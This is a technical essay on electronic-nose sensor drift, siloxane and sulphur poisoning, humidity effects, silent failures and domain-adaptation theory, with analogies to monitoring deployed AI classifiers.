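# What electronic-nose drift teaches about AI perception that degrades in use

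## How an electronic nose learns odours and how it can fail unnoticed

An electronic nose identifies smells using an array of partly selective gas sensors and a trained classifier, a program that assigns the sensors' combined response to an odour category. Gardner and Bartlett's original definition, quoted in *Odour Profiling for Animal Management and Behavioural Manipulation*, has the same two components. Di Carlo and Falasconi, in *Drift Correction Methods for Gas Chemical Sensors in Artificial Olfaction Systems*, date the modern field to 1982, when Persaud and Dodd sorted odours with a small array of metal-oxide devices. The name followed in 1987, and commercial instruments in the early 1990s. Engineers have since tried electronic noses on food, crops, human breath and the air around landfill sites.

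The sensors age, and some chemicals poison them, so the same gas starts to produce a different signal, but the classifier doesn't change. According to Di Carlo and Falasconi, trained models can become useless within weeks or a few months, and the system then needs complete recalibration. AI systems face a related problem when a hospital replaces the scanner that supplies a diagnostic model's images, or when a developer updates a neural network that a smaller classifier depends on. In each case the system still produces labels, and they look much as they did before.

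### From clean air to a label

Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, published 700 measurements from a commercial device with 62 tin-dioxide sensors, which register gases as changes in electrical resistance. Each measurement follows the same 20-minute cycle. Clean, humidified air from a cylinder first flows over the sensors to give a baseline reading. The device then routes vapour from a sample bottle into the sensor chamber, which changes the sensors' resistance. Finally, clean air returns and the sensors recover, though not always completely. In one first-day recording of diacetyl, sensor 1 read 591,887 ohms at the start and 596,264 ohms at the end, about 0.7% higher.

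Software then reduces each sensor's curve to a few numbers, the features. Wörner and colleagues compute four. One is the mean resistance over the last ten readings in the sample gas, another the slope of the first thirty, and another the ratio of the baseline before exposure to the baseline after it. The remaining feature is the relative response:

(R_sample − R_baseline) / R_baseline

Four features from each of 62 sensors give 248 numbers, which together define one point in a 248-dimensional space. Other designs keep far fewer numbers. Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, divided the readings from each of 14 sensor channels by that channel's mean over 100 clean-air readings and gave the classifier only the 14 steady values.

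In training, the classifier receives many such points with their correct names, and an algorithm fits boundaries between the groups. In use, it receives an unnamed point and returns the name of the region where the point falls. If the user wants a concentration, a regression model replaces the classifier.

Some devices have no clean-air phase. Marco and Gutiérrez-Gálvez, in *Signal and Data Processing for Machine Olfaction and Chemical Sensing*, describe a simpler arrangement, typical of low-cost safety alarms, in which the sensors sit directly in the monitored air. Their owners therefore have no regular baseline reading that might reveal a change in the sensors.

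### A category spread over many sensors

A selective sensor for each gas would make the readings easier to interpret, but natural smells are mixtures of many compounds. For breath or outdoor air, *Nanobiosensors* notes, designers often prefer sensors with broad, overlapping responses, because one array can then cover all or most of the compounds of interest. The price is that no single reading identifies anything. *Electronic Nose-Based Exhaled Volatile Organic Compound Pattern Recognition and Multivariate Signal Analysis* writes the resistance change of sensor i as

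ΔR_i = f(C_1, C_2, …, C_n, T, RH)

where the C terms are the concentrations of the compounds that act on the sensor, T is temperature and RH relative humidity. One number depends on many unknowns. The same ΔR could come from a little ethanol, from a lot of something else, or partly from damp air. The odour category therefore exists only in the joint pattern.

Suppose an electronic nose has two sensors. Ethanol moves sensor A by 40 units and sensor B by 20, while acetone moves both by 20, so the classifier can separate the gases by the ratio of the two signals. If sensor A then loses half its sensitivity and B loses none, ethanol moves both sensors by 20. Both readings are within the normal range, and the classifier labels the gas as acetone. If both sensors had lost half their sensitivity, the ratio would have stayed the same and the classifier would still have identified ethanol, but any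 estimate of its concentration would have been wrong. *Learning Domain-Invariant Subspace using Domain Features and Independence Maximization* (Yan, Kou and Zhang, 2016) describes this kind of concentration error, in which a signal that once indicated a low concentration comes to indicate a high one as sensitivity decays.

Clean-air readings help correct some of this drift. If drift adds a constant δ to every reading, so that y = x + δ, subtracting the clean-air baseline removes it. If drift multiplies every reading by (1 + δ), dividing by the baseline removes it. Di Carlo and Falasconi, who set out this algebra, argue that real drift generally takes neither form, whereas Marco and Gutiérrez-Gálvez call simple baseline correction effective. Both can be right about different sensors. The correction works to the extent that a sensor's readings in clean air and in gas change together. In the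 example above, sensor A could lose half its response to ethanol while its clean-air reading stayed the same.

### The vocabulary of drift and repair

Sensor drift, strictly defined, is a change over time in a sensor's response to the same gas under the same conditions. Wörner and colleagues separate first-order drift, which comes from ageing or poisoning of the sensor, from second-order drift, which comes from changes in surroundings such as humidity and temperature. Second-order drift fits the strict definition poorly because the conditions have changed, but it is still called drift. Sensor poisoning is a lasting or slowly reversible loss of response after chemicals bind to the sensor surface. It is unrelated to data poisoning in computer security, where an attacker plants corrupted examples in a training set.

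Checking whether a working system still answers correctly requires a reference sample, an input whose correct answer is known. Operators of air-pollution analysers use clean air for a zero check and a known concentration of a known gas for a span check. The US environmental regulator has urged monitoring networks to run both (EPA, 2017). According to the official definition in the manual for Teledyne API's *Model 200A NO* analyser, two points are enough for an instrument whose output rises in a nearly straight line with concentration. The manual for Teledyne API's *Model T300/T300M CO Analyzer* adds that a check involving only part of the system gives no information about the rest. Checks on an electronic nose plausibly leave a similar gap even when the gas passes through the whole device, because a correct answer for one reference gas does not show that the pattern for another gas is unchanged.

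Checking and repairing a sensor array takes much more work than doing so for a single sensor, as Rudnitskaya (2018) explains in *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues*. A pH electrode needs a series of buffer solutions, while an array needs many reference samples, some of them hard to obtain, because its model relates many overlapping signals at once. Recalibration means refitting or correcting the model with new reference samples from the same instrument. Calibration transfer means making a model built on one instrument, or on one state of an instrument, work on another with few reference samples. Even new hardware can need calibration transfer, since Marco and Gutiérrez-Gálvez show eleven nominally identical sensors whose curves for the same vapour vary markedly.

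Unlabelled adaptation updates the model without reference samples. It trains on new inputs whose correct answers are unknown, often using the model's own predictions as labels. Siwek and colleagues call this kind of self-training fragile, because an early mistake can enter the next round of training as if it were a correct answer.

### Why there is always a label

Many neural classifiers end in a function called softmax, which turns a raw score z for each known category into a share:

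p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The shares add up to one for every input, and none is set aside for "something else". They depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 5, 1 and 1 give the leading category 96%, as do scores of −5, −9 and −9. A high share therefore means that one name fits better than the others on the list, and it can occur even when none of them fits.

Other designs also force a choice. *Adaptive E-Nose* describes comparing a new pattern with a stored library and giving it the name of its closest match. *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift* (Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen, 2020) describes a set of pairwise classifiers that decide by majority vote. In the recognition test of *Electronic Nose Testing Procedure for the Definition of Minimum Performance Requirements*, every measurement receives an odour class, which the tester compares with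 the true one. This exposes errors, but in ordinary use nobody has the true class to compare against.

Siwek and colleagues found that a classifier's confidence does little to reveal an unfamiliar odour. They recorded vapours from oak acorns infected with five root pathogens, plus an uninfected control, then withheld each pathogen in turn from training and tested the classifiers on it. The classifiers were right about 99% of the time on the categories they were trained on. The team measured how well softmax confidence separated the withheld pathogen from the known classes using the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar sample is scored as more novel than a random familiar one. Confidence scored 0.57, compared with 0.5 for chance. Distance from the known classes in the network's internal feature space scored 0.97.

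Those figures need some caution. The 330 readings per class came from only fifteen jars, and the data file did not identify the separate cultures, so training and test readings may have been too similar. On a second data set, with drifting sensors, a combination of classifiers scored higher on average than distance, but the differences were not statistically significant. A withheld pathogen is also a new odour, whereas drift changes how an aged sensor responds to a familiar one. The confidence figure is probably nearly useless under drift too, but this experiment did not test that.

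Giving the classifier an "unknown" option helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that drift also disturbs the threshold between known and unknown, so a threshold set in one condition may fail completely in another. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.998, but they trained and tested it separately at each of five distances from the gas source, so the result doesn't show whether a threshold still works when conditions change.

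A silent failure is a rise in errors that triggers no alarm because the outputs, and often the stated confidence, still look normal. AI engineers use the term too. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that run large language models, contrasts loud faults, such as crashes and error codes, with silent ones, where the service returns a success code and passes every standard health check but fails at the task. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classed 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the fault through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Two of the four incidents caused by model drift were silent, compared with none of the four infrastructure failures. The sample is small and not random, and it excludes failures that nobody discovered.

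### Instrument, world and meaning

Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers trained a model and the data it meets in use. With X for the input and Y for the category, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three forms:

- Covariate shift: the inputs P(X) change, while the relation P(Y|X) between input and category holds.
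- Label shift: the frequency of categories P(Y) changes, as with seasonal flu, while each category keeps its usual appearance P(X|Y).
- Concept drift: the relation P(Y|X) changes, while the inputs keep their distribution.

A detector's alarms can become much less reliable simply because the odour becomes rarer. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the samples that carry an odour and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. When half the samples carry the odour, 95% of its alarms are correct, but when one in a hundred does, only about 16% are, even though the sensors and classifier have not changed.

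Sensor drift fits this scheme only partly. In the two-sensor example the inputs moved, which resembles covariate shift, but the pattern of 20 and 20 that used to mean acetone now also means ethanol, so the relation between input and category changed as well. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses a term that fits better, conditional shift, for a change in P(X|Y), where the same category produces different signals. The difference matters in practice because tests for covariate shift assume that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, and Dolin and colleagues concede that users typically cannot verify this without testing for it explicitly.

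A classification by cause is more useful for deciding what to repair. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a variable Z for the physical reality behind an image, and list five types of shift. The types fall into three places, although that grouping is an inference from their scheme:

- The instrument. The same anatomy yields a different image, for instance when a model developed on a high-resolution research scanner goes to work on an ordinary clinical one.
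- The world. The patients differ, or the frequency of the disease, or the way it shows in the body.
- The meaning of the category. The same image would receive a different label, because a hospital uses another grading scale or its annotators have different experience.

For an electronic nose, Z is the air at the inlet. A worn sensor is a change in the instrument, and a new source of odour nearby is a change in the world. Meaning can change too, since operators sometimes use human smell panels to calibrate the device, and a different panel may judge the same air differently. Humidity involves both the world and the instrument, because it is a change in the air that alters the sensors' signal for the same odour.

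New reference samples can correct for a changed instrument. When the meaning has changed, the old labels are out of date, and Castro and colleagues see little alternative to recalibrating them or re-annotating part of the data. A model's outputs alone may not show which repair is needed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a change in image characteristics can alter those outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is.

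### Counterparts in AI systems

The table matches the parts of an electronic nose with those of an AI system. In the table, a probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as harmfulness, from a neural network's internal activations.

| Electronic nose | AI system |
|---|---|
| Sensor array | Camera, scanner or underlying neural network |
| Feature vector | Image features or internal activations |
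| Classifier | Image classifier or probe |
| Odour label | Diagnosis, object name or "harmful" |
| Aged, poisoned or replaced sensor | Replaced scanner or updated network |
| Reference gas | Labelled test case |

Researchers have drawn some of these connections themselves. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) was explicitly offered to artificial intelligence researchers as well as sensor chemists for work on "sensor/concept drift". Zhang and Zhang (2015), in *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems*, treated drifted data as a new domain and used domain adaptation, a family of methods from machine learning and computer vision for carrying a model from one kind of data to another. Yan and colleagues ran the same adaptation method on two electronic-nose data sets, one set of spectrometer readings and a standard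 test of visual object recognition. *LDAC-Net* (2026) compares subtracting earlier sensor readings to suppress slow drift with a technique from speech recognition.

The other correspondences are inferred, especially the one between an aged sensor array and an updated network read by a probe. Shared methods show that the two problems have a similar mathematical form, but not that errors grow at similar rates or that a remedy will work equally well in both. Yan and colleagues note that most adaptation methods are designed for discrete domains, whereas a sensor often drifts continuously. A network update is a discrete change with a known date. A developer who keeps the old version can also run the same inputs through both versions, which is impossible with a drifted sensor because its earlier state no longer exists.

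## Evidence from sensor chemistry: ageing, poisoning and humidity

Most electronic noses use metal-oxide sensors, which work only when hot and exposed to the air they measure. The heat that makes them sensitive also slowly changes their structure, and the exposure lets contaminants reach the surface. Both lead to drift, and materials researchers have explained in some detail how.

### From surface reaction to resistance

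The sensing film is usually tin dioxide, and a heater typically keeps it at 200 to 500 °C, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation in Metal Oxide Semiconductor* (2026). At these temperatures, oxygen from the air settles on the film's grains and captures electrons from them. This creates an energy barrier where two grains meet, so the film's resistance is high in clean air. A reducing gas, such as ethanol, acetone or carbon monoxide, reacts with the captured oxygen and frees the electrons, which lowers the resistance. Oxidising gases such as nitrogen dioxide raise it.

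Schultealbert, Uzun and colleagues (2020), in *Siloxane treatment of metal oxide semiconductor gas sensors in temperature-cycled operation*, write the steps as

O₂ + e⁻ ⇌ O₂⁻

O₂⁻ + e⁻ → 2O⁻

R + O⁻ → RO + e⁻

where R is the reducing gas. The two oxygen reactions charge the surface, and the reaction with R discharges it. A steady reading reflects the balance between charging and discharging. Anything that slows one more than the other therefore changes the signal, even if the gas concentration stays the same.

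### Six causes of drift

The table lists the main causes of drift. The time scale for temperature is inferred from how fast the weather changes, and the one for residue from how long experimenters flush their equipment.

| Cause | Time scale | Reversible? | What shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain growth | Months to years | No | Baseline, sensitivity |
| Phase change, electrode diffusion | Slow, under prolonged heating | No | Baseline, sensitivity, probably selectivity |
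| Sulphur and silicone poisoning | Days to years, depending on dose | Mostly not | Baseline, sensitivity, selectivity |
| Humidity | Hours to seasons | Largely | Baseline, sensitivity |
| Temperature | Hours to seasons | Largely | Mainly sensitivity |
| Residue from earlier samples | Minutes to hours | Usually, with clean air | Mainly baseline |

**Grain growth.** Small grains respond strongly because they have a lot of surface for their volume, but heat makes them merge into larger ones. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Metal Oxide Semiconductor Gas Sensors*, give a formula for the critical temperature:

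T = 420 (log t)^(3/4)

with T in °C and the grain size t in nanometres. If the logarithm is to base ten, grains of 10 nm start to grow at 420 °C and grains of 4 nm at about 287 °C. Both temperatures are within the normal working range, and the smallest, most responsive grains are the least stable.

**Phase change and electrode diffusion.** Prolonged heating can crystallise amorphous tin dioxide and make the catalyst particles in the film clump together. Makers add these particles, often platinum or palladium, to strengthen the sensor's response, so clumping probably affects the response to some gases more than others. Gold electrodes are stable over the long term but can diffuse into the material beneath them at fairly low temperatures, and platinum electrodes adhere poorly. Designers often vary a sensor's temperature to help it distinguish gases, but Chai and colleagues warn that the resulting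 stress can rupture the film.

Sulphur compounds poison sensors by binding to the oxide and its catalysts. Chai and colleagues report that hydrogen sulphide has a stronger effect than sulphur dioxide, and that sulphur compounds affect palladium more than platinum. Silicone poisoning is harder to avoid, because cosmetics, sealants and printing inks give off siloxanes, which are volatile silicon compounds. These break down on a hot sensor and leave solid silica behind.

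Schultealbert and colleagues exposed a commercial tin-dioxide sensor to a siloxane in twelve steps. After each step, they measured how quickly the sensor's surface reacted with hydrogen, acetone and carbon monoxide. Three hours at 11 parts per million (ppm) cut the reaction rate by about 40% for hydrogen and 60% for the other two gases. They equate this dose with six to twelve months in a home with siloxane levels near the top of the range. After the second step, equivalent to 18 months to three years, the rate had fallen by 70% for hydrogen and 95% for the other two.

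The sensor's steady response was a poor indicator of this damage. It hardly changed after the first exposure, and for hydrogen it later rose above its original level, even though hydrogen was reacting more slowly than before. The response rose because poisoning had slowed the charging by oxygen even more, so a more damaged sensor can give a stronger signal.

Poisoning can also be much faster. Rüffer, Hoehne and Bühler (2018), in *New Digital Metal-Oxide (MOx) Sensor Platform*, operated a conventional sensor inside a mobile phone, whose parts give off siloxanes. Within two weeks, its response to ethanol had fallen almost to zero. The three worked for the sensor maker Sensirion and were presenting its more resistant product. In their accelerated test, which ran for 200 hours at 250 parts per million, two conventional sensors lost over 90% of their response. They describe the test as approximating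 ten years at 40 parts per billion, but multiplying concentration by time gives about fourteen times that dose. The phone result doesn't depend on this conversion.

**Humidity.** Water reacts with the captured oxygen and takes up places on the surface that other gases would use. There is also far more water than target gas. Chai and colleagues calculate that 20–80% relative humidity at 38 °C means 14,000–56,000 ppm of water, while the target gas may be present at tens of ppm or less. *Physical Confounding Factors Affecting Gas Sensors Response* (Robbiani, Lotesoriere and colleagues, 2023) concludes that humidity generally shifts the baseline and weakens the response. It adds that switching between reference air and a sample with different humidity changes the resistance even when no odour is present.

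Much of the error from humidity is predictable. Rüffer and colleagues found that humidity distorted ethanol readings by up to 40%, but almost identically in 32 sensors of the same model. The chip could use a separate humidity sensor to remove most of the error. Some of the effect may last, however. Chai and colleagues also link changes in adsorbed water to the ageing of tin-dioxide sensors.

The surface reactions depend mainly on the temperature of the film, which the heater controls, and less on the temperature of the incoming air. Many simple sensors don't measure and correct their own heater temperature, so changes in their surroundings affect them more. Temperature and humidity also interact. Robbiani and colleagues cite an experiment in which responses were weakest when both were highest.

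Residual vapour on a sensor or in its tubing can carry over into the next measurement. To prevent this, Schultealbert and colleagues flushed their system with clean air for at least an hour between gases, and Rüffer and colleagues used a separate gas system for siloxane tests to avoid contaminating the other one. An instrument that samples continuously in the field may have no pause for flushing.

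### Why the pattern changes shape

As in the earlier two-sensor example, the pattern keeps its shape only if all the sensors lose sensitivity equally. But designers choose sensors that differ in oxide, catalyst or working temperature so that the array can tell odours apart, and these differences also make the sensors age and react to poisons at different rates. A sulphur leak, for example, would probably harm a sensor with palladium more than one with platinum. Humidity can also affect sensors unevenly. Robbiani and colleagues describe a set of sensors in which damp air weakened some responses and left others unchanged.

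In *Long term stability of metal oxide-based gas sensors for e-nose environmental applications*, Romain and Nicolas ran two arrays with the same six commercial sensor models side by side in one chamber for more than three years. Sensors of the same model changed differently over time, so replacing a sensor did not simply restore the old pattern.

A single sensor can also lose its responses to different gases at different rates, which limits how much drift one reference gas can correct. If a sensor's reaction signal started at 100 units for both hydrogen and acetone, the losses that Schultealbert and colleagues measured at their second step would reduce it to 30 for hydrogen and 5 for acetone. Scaling the output until hydrogen reads 100 again would bring acetone only to about 17. The sensor in that experiment became less selective even earlier. After the first exposure, its signals for the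 two gases across five temperatures were nearly parallel, which made the gases very hard to tell apart by pattern.

### The detector that reads zero

A poisoned catalytic-bead detector for flammable gas can fail completely without any visible sign. These detectors each give a single reading and have no odour classifier, so they are not electronic noses. Each contains two heated beads, only one of which carries a catalyst. Flammable gas burns on the catalyst, and the heat raises the resistance of the wire inside that bead. According to the US health agency CDC, the other bead compensates for changes in temperature, pressure and humidity, and a bridge circuit measures the difference between the two.

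Siloxane attacks the bead with the catalyst. According to *Towards Low Temperature Operation of Catalytic Gas Sensors*, one common siloxane increasingly forms silicon dioxide on the bead above 300 °C, and conventional beads run at more than 450 °C. In simplified form, the reading is

reading = s × c

where c is the gas concentration and s is the fraction of the original sensitivity that remains. In clean air c is zero, so the reading is zero whatever the value of s. In a fully poisoned detector s is zero, so the reading is zero whatever the value of c. Partial poisoning is dangerous as well. Suppose the alarm is set at 20% of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration at which the gas can explode. A detector with a quarter of its sensitivity left would show 15% when the true level was 60%, and the alarm would stay silent.

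The equipment vendor ICS Schneider warns that a poisoned detector can start normally, show a stable zero and report no internal fault. Operators run regular span checks because only these reveal lost sensitivity. A zero check can reveal other problems, such as a zero shift caused by prolonged exposure to concentrated methane.

Mining researchers knew by 1978 that silicone vapour could poison methane sensors. *Silicone Vapor Poisoning of Catalytic Methane Sensors* (1978) reported that activated charcoal could extend the sensors' life. A silicone factory in Waukegan, Illinois, had the same problem four decades later. According to the US chemical accident investigator's report, the CSB's *Chemical Reaction, Hydrogen Release, Explosion, and Fire at AB Specialty Silicones* (2021), the company installed two detectors for a trial around October 2018. During scheduled maintenance around March 2019,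 employees found that neither sensor responded and blamed silicone. The company had not replaced the sensors by 3 May, when hydrogen from a mixing error exploded and killed four workers.

The poisoned detectors did not cause the explosion. They were in a different area, the company had not approved them for official use, and it had not installed them for the process that released the hydrogen. But CSB concluded that workers stayed in the building partly because it lacked a working detection and alarm system. One manager told investigators that no hydrogen detector would work around silicone. That is probably too broad. The tin-dioxide sensor that Schultealbert and colleagues tested still responded to hydrogen after heavy exposure, though nobody tried it in this factory.

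Some metal-oxide sensors can reveal poisoning in clean air, because their resistance there depends on the same surface that the poison damages. Schüler, Sauerwald and Schütze (2015), in *A novel approach for detecting HMDSO poisoning of metal oxide gas sensors*, ran a tin-dioxide sensor through repeated temperature cycles and trained a classifier to recognise five levels of siloxane exposure. The classifier was right 97.5% of the time on clean-air readings, and 81.2% when the readings also included carbon monoxide and ethanol. A second experiment, with a different cycle and six levels, reached 80.3% in clean air. The method could show when to replace a sensor, but its accuracy depends on the design.

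### Two meanings of poisoning

Schultealbert and colleagues trace the term "poisoning", as used for sensors, to catalysis, where it means a loss of surface activity. Sensor poisoning can happen without anyone intending it, whereas data poisoning in machine learning is a deliberate attack on the training set. Siloxane from something as ordinary as a cosmetic usually reaches a sensor after the model has been trained, and it leaves the model unchanged.

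Sensor poisoning and data poisoning therefore need different defences. Checking where the training data came from would not reveal a poisoned sensor. Retraining on the original data would not help either, because those data are correct but describe the sensor as it used to be. An attacker who poisons training data may make the model fail only on chosen inputs, to avoid suspicion. Silicone can also damage some of a sensor's responses and spare others, but surface chemistry determines which.

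The two problems could occur together in an electronic nose that adapts using unlabelled data, because mislabelled readings from a poisoned sensor could enter the training data without any attacker.

### From damage to wrong labels

Materials experiments are good at identifying causes because researchers can control the gas, the humidity and the dose of poison. But these experiments usually measure changes in resistance or reaction rate, which do not directly show how many samples an electronic nose would mislabel.

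Schüler and colleagues first fitted a classifier to readings from an unpoisoned sensor. After exposures of up to 340 ppm-minutes (concentration multiplied by time), the readings had shifted so far that the classifier could no longer identify gases reliably. The researchers then took two new sensors of the same model, changed the temperature cycle and gave the classifier the shape of each curve instead of its absolute values. With these changes, the classifier identified every sample from one sensor correctly even after 900 ppm-minutes, and results for the other were similar.

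That success is limited because the classifier only had to separate clean air, carbon monoxide and ethanol, and 900 ppm-minutes is less than half the first dose that Schultealbert and colleagues used. By their conversion, 900 ppm-minutes represents roughly three to five months in a home with high siloxane levels. Chai and colleagues argue that a commercial sensor should last at least two to three years, but note that tests that long are hard to run, that companies often keep stability data secret and that there is no agreed measure of stability.

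An electronic nose's error rate depends on how its sensors age, which odours it samples, and how close the patterns of those odours lie to the classifier's boundaries. Even a complete record of sensor ageing is therefore not enough to determine the error rate. Measuring it requires running reference samples through the whole instrument as it ages.

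## Theory: what can be known about errors without known samples

Reference samples take time and money, while a working electronic nose produces unlabelled readings continuously. Operators would therefore like to judge from those readings alone whether the classifier still works. Theorists have proved that this is impossible in general, and their proofs help show what extra knowledge would make it possible. An example with two sensors and two gases shows most of the difficulty and is small enough to check by hand.

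### Two sensors, two gases

Both sensors read 0 in clean air. Gas A gives the readings (2, 1), with sensor 1 first, and gas B gives (1, 2). The classifier calculates the probability of A from the difference between the readings:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−6(x₁ − x₂)))

When the sensors are new, the classifier labels both gases correctly with 99.8% confidence. Suppose poisoning then leaves sensor 1 with 30% of its sensitivity. Gas A now gives (0.6, 1), which the classifier labels as B with about 92% confidence. Gas B gives (0.3, 2), which it still labels as B with nearly 100% confidence. If the two gases are equally common, accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%, but mean confidence has fallen only to about 96%.

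A zero check passes, as it does with a poisoned catalytic-bead detector. A span check with gas A fails because sensor 1 reads 0.6 instead of 2. A span check with gas B also fails if the operator compares the readings, because sensor 1 reads 0.3 instead of 1. But an operator who looked only at the label for gas B would see the correct answer.

The next table follows the same fault as it develops.

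| Sensitivity left in sensor 1 | Label for gas A | Confidence in that label | Mean confidence, both gases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 60% | A | 77% | 88% | 100% |
| 40% | B | 77% | 88% | 50% |
| 30% | B | 92% | 96% | 50% |
| 0% | B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 50% |

Mean confidence is the same at 60% and 40% sensitivity, although accuracy halves between those two points. Confidence dips while the readings for gas A cross the classifier's boundary, then recovers. It is slightly higher with a dead sensor than with a new one.

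Other statistics do reveal this fault. The readings have moved to values that never occurred in training, and the classifier has stopped answering A. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define unsupervised model monitoring as a comparison of this kind. It raises an alarm when the distribution of outputs O differs from an earlier one by more than a set amount:

δ(P(O_t), P(O_t₀)) > ε

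In the example, the share of A answers drops from half to zero, so the alarm would go off. It would also go off if gas A stopped arriving, in which case every answer would be correct. The alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the classifier is wrong.

### A fault that leaves no trace

Now suppose that the two patterns exchange places, so that A gives (1, 2) and B gives (2, 1). Crossing the two sensor cables would cause this. If the gases are equally common, half the readings are still (2, 1) and half are still (1, 2), but the classifier now gives the wrong answer every time, with 99.8% confidence.

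No analysis of the unlabelled readings can expose this. An alarm is a rule that takes a set of readings and returns yes or no. Because the readings have the same distribution before and after the exchange,

P(alarm | patterns exchanged) = P(alarm | patterns unchanged)

A rule with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore detects the exchange 5% of the time, however it is designed and however many readings it uses. A single reference sample of either gas would reveal the fault.

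The problem doesn't depend on the exact symmetry, which is unusual. If gas A had made up 70% of the samples, exchanging the patterns would cut the share of (2, 1) readings from 70% to 30%, and a monitor could detect the change. But the same readings would appear if the sensors had not drifted and gas A had fallen to 30% of the samples. Accuracy would be 0% if the patterns had been exchanged and 100% if gas A had only become rarer.

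### What the theorems prove

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled data from the old conditions, Q, and only unlabelled data from the new ones, P. They examined three assumptions that might let it succeed:

- The old and new inputs are similar. The measure is d = 2 sup |Q(S) − P(S)|, twice the largest difference in probability that Q and P give to any region S on which two of the available classifiers could disagree.
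- Some available classifier works well in both conditions. The measure is λ, the lowest achievable sum of its two error rates.
- Covariate shift holds, meaning that every input keeps its label.

Earlier work had shown that the first two assumptions are enough together, because the new error of any classifier h obeys

Err_P(h) ≤ Err_Q(h) + λ + d

Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either of them. For any algorithm, and however large the samples, there is a case in which the learner has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new inputs.

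Their proof resembles the exchanged patterns. It constructs two labellings that agree on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones. The learner receives identical data under both, so it cannot tell which is correct. For any classifier it produces, the error rates on the new inputs under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or more.

Covariate shift, the assumption that inputs keep their labels, does not constrain the labels of inputs that never occurred before. In the simplest example from the paper, the old inputs lie at odd multiples of a small number and all have the label 0, while the new inputs lie at even multiples and all have the label 1. No input has changed its label and the two sets are finely interleaved, yet the best simple threshold for the old data fails on nearly all the new data.

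The two sensor faults violate different assumptions. With the worn sensor, λ is zero because the rule "answer A if sensor 2 reads below 1.5" is right both before and after the wear, but d is at its maximum of 2 because none of the old readings recur. With the exchanged patterns, d is zero and λ is one because any classifier that is right about a reading in one state is wrong about it in the other.

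The same ambiguity affects repairs. One common method gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that look identical to the learner. Reweighting cuts the error from nearly 100% to nearly zero in one task and does the reverse in the other.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating the accuracy of a fixed classifier is, in general, as hard as finding a better one. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy can be worked out only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine P(Y|X), the relation between the new inputs and their labels.

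They illustrate the point with overlapping bell curves, but a discrete version is easier to follow. Suppose gas A produces pattern 1 in 90% of samples and pattern 2 in the rest, while gas B produces pattern 1 in 30%. The classifier answers A for pattern 1 and B for pattern 2. With equal numbers of the gases, it is right 80% of the time, and pattern 1 makes up 60% of the readings. Later that share rises to 84%. There are two simple explanations:

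- Label shift: the gases behave as before, but A now makes up 90% of the samples. Accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.
- Covariate shift: each pattern still indicates the same gas as often as before, which is 75% of the time for pattern 1 and 87.5% for pattern 2. Accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, but accuracy has risen in one and fallen in the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that every method of estimating accuracy without labels relies on some assumption about the shift, stated or not.

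Their own method is no exception, though it often works well. It uses labelled data from the old conditions to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on that data. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error under the new conditions. For natural variations of ImageNet, a standard image collection, the best version's estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When the images showed kinds of object absent from training, such as new varieties within a known category, the average gap reached about 18 points on one data set.

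The two-sensor example shows how such a method can succeed and then fail. The threshold here is 99.75%, just below the lowest confidence the classifier gives when the sensors are new. When sensor 1 has 30% of its sensitivity left, the classifier's confidence is below the threshold for every gas A reading, and the method correctly estimates the error at 50%. When sensor 1 has no sensitivity left, confidence in those readings has risen back above the threshold, so the method estimates zero error although the true error is still 50%.

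### When a gradual change can be followed

Sensors often drift slowly, and a series of small changes can reveal more than comparing the first state with the last. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) analysed gradual self-training in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, citing sensor ageing as one motivation. In this form of unlabelled adaptation, the classifier labels each batch of readings in turn and is retrained on those labels.

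In the worn-sensor example, this works if the batches are close enough together. Suppose sensor 1's sensitivity falls from 100% to 80%, 60%, 40% and finally 30%, and after each step the algorithm moves the boundary to midway between the two groups of readings. Every label stays correct. If the instrument is instead switched off while sensor 1 falls from 100% to 30%, the old classifier labels everything B, and retraining on those labels only reinforces the mistake.

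Kumar and colleagues give conditions under which the error stays bounded:

- At every stage, some linear classifier separates the two classes with a clear margin and few errors.
- Between stages, no reading within a class moves further than that margin.
- The proportions of the classes stay the same.
- The readings are not too large on average.

They also require regularisation, which limits the size of the model's weights. Without it, the algorithm can fit its own labels by keeping the old boundary, so the classifier need not adapt.

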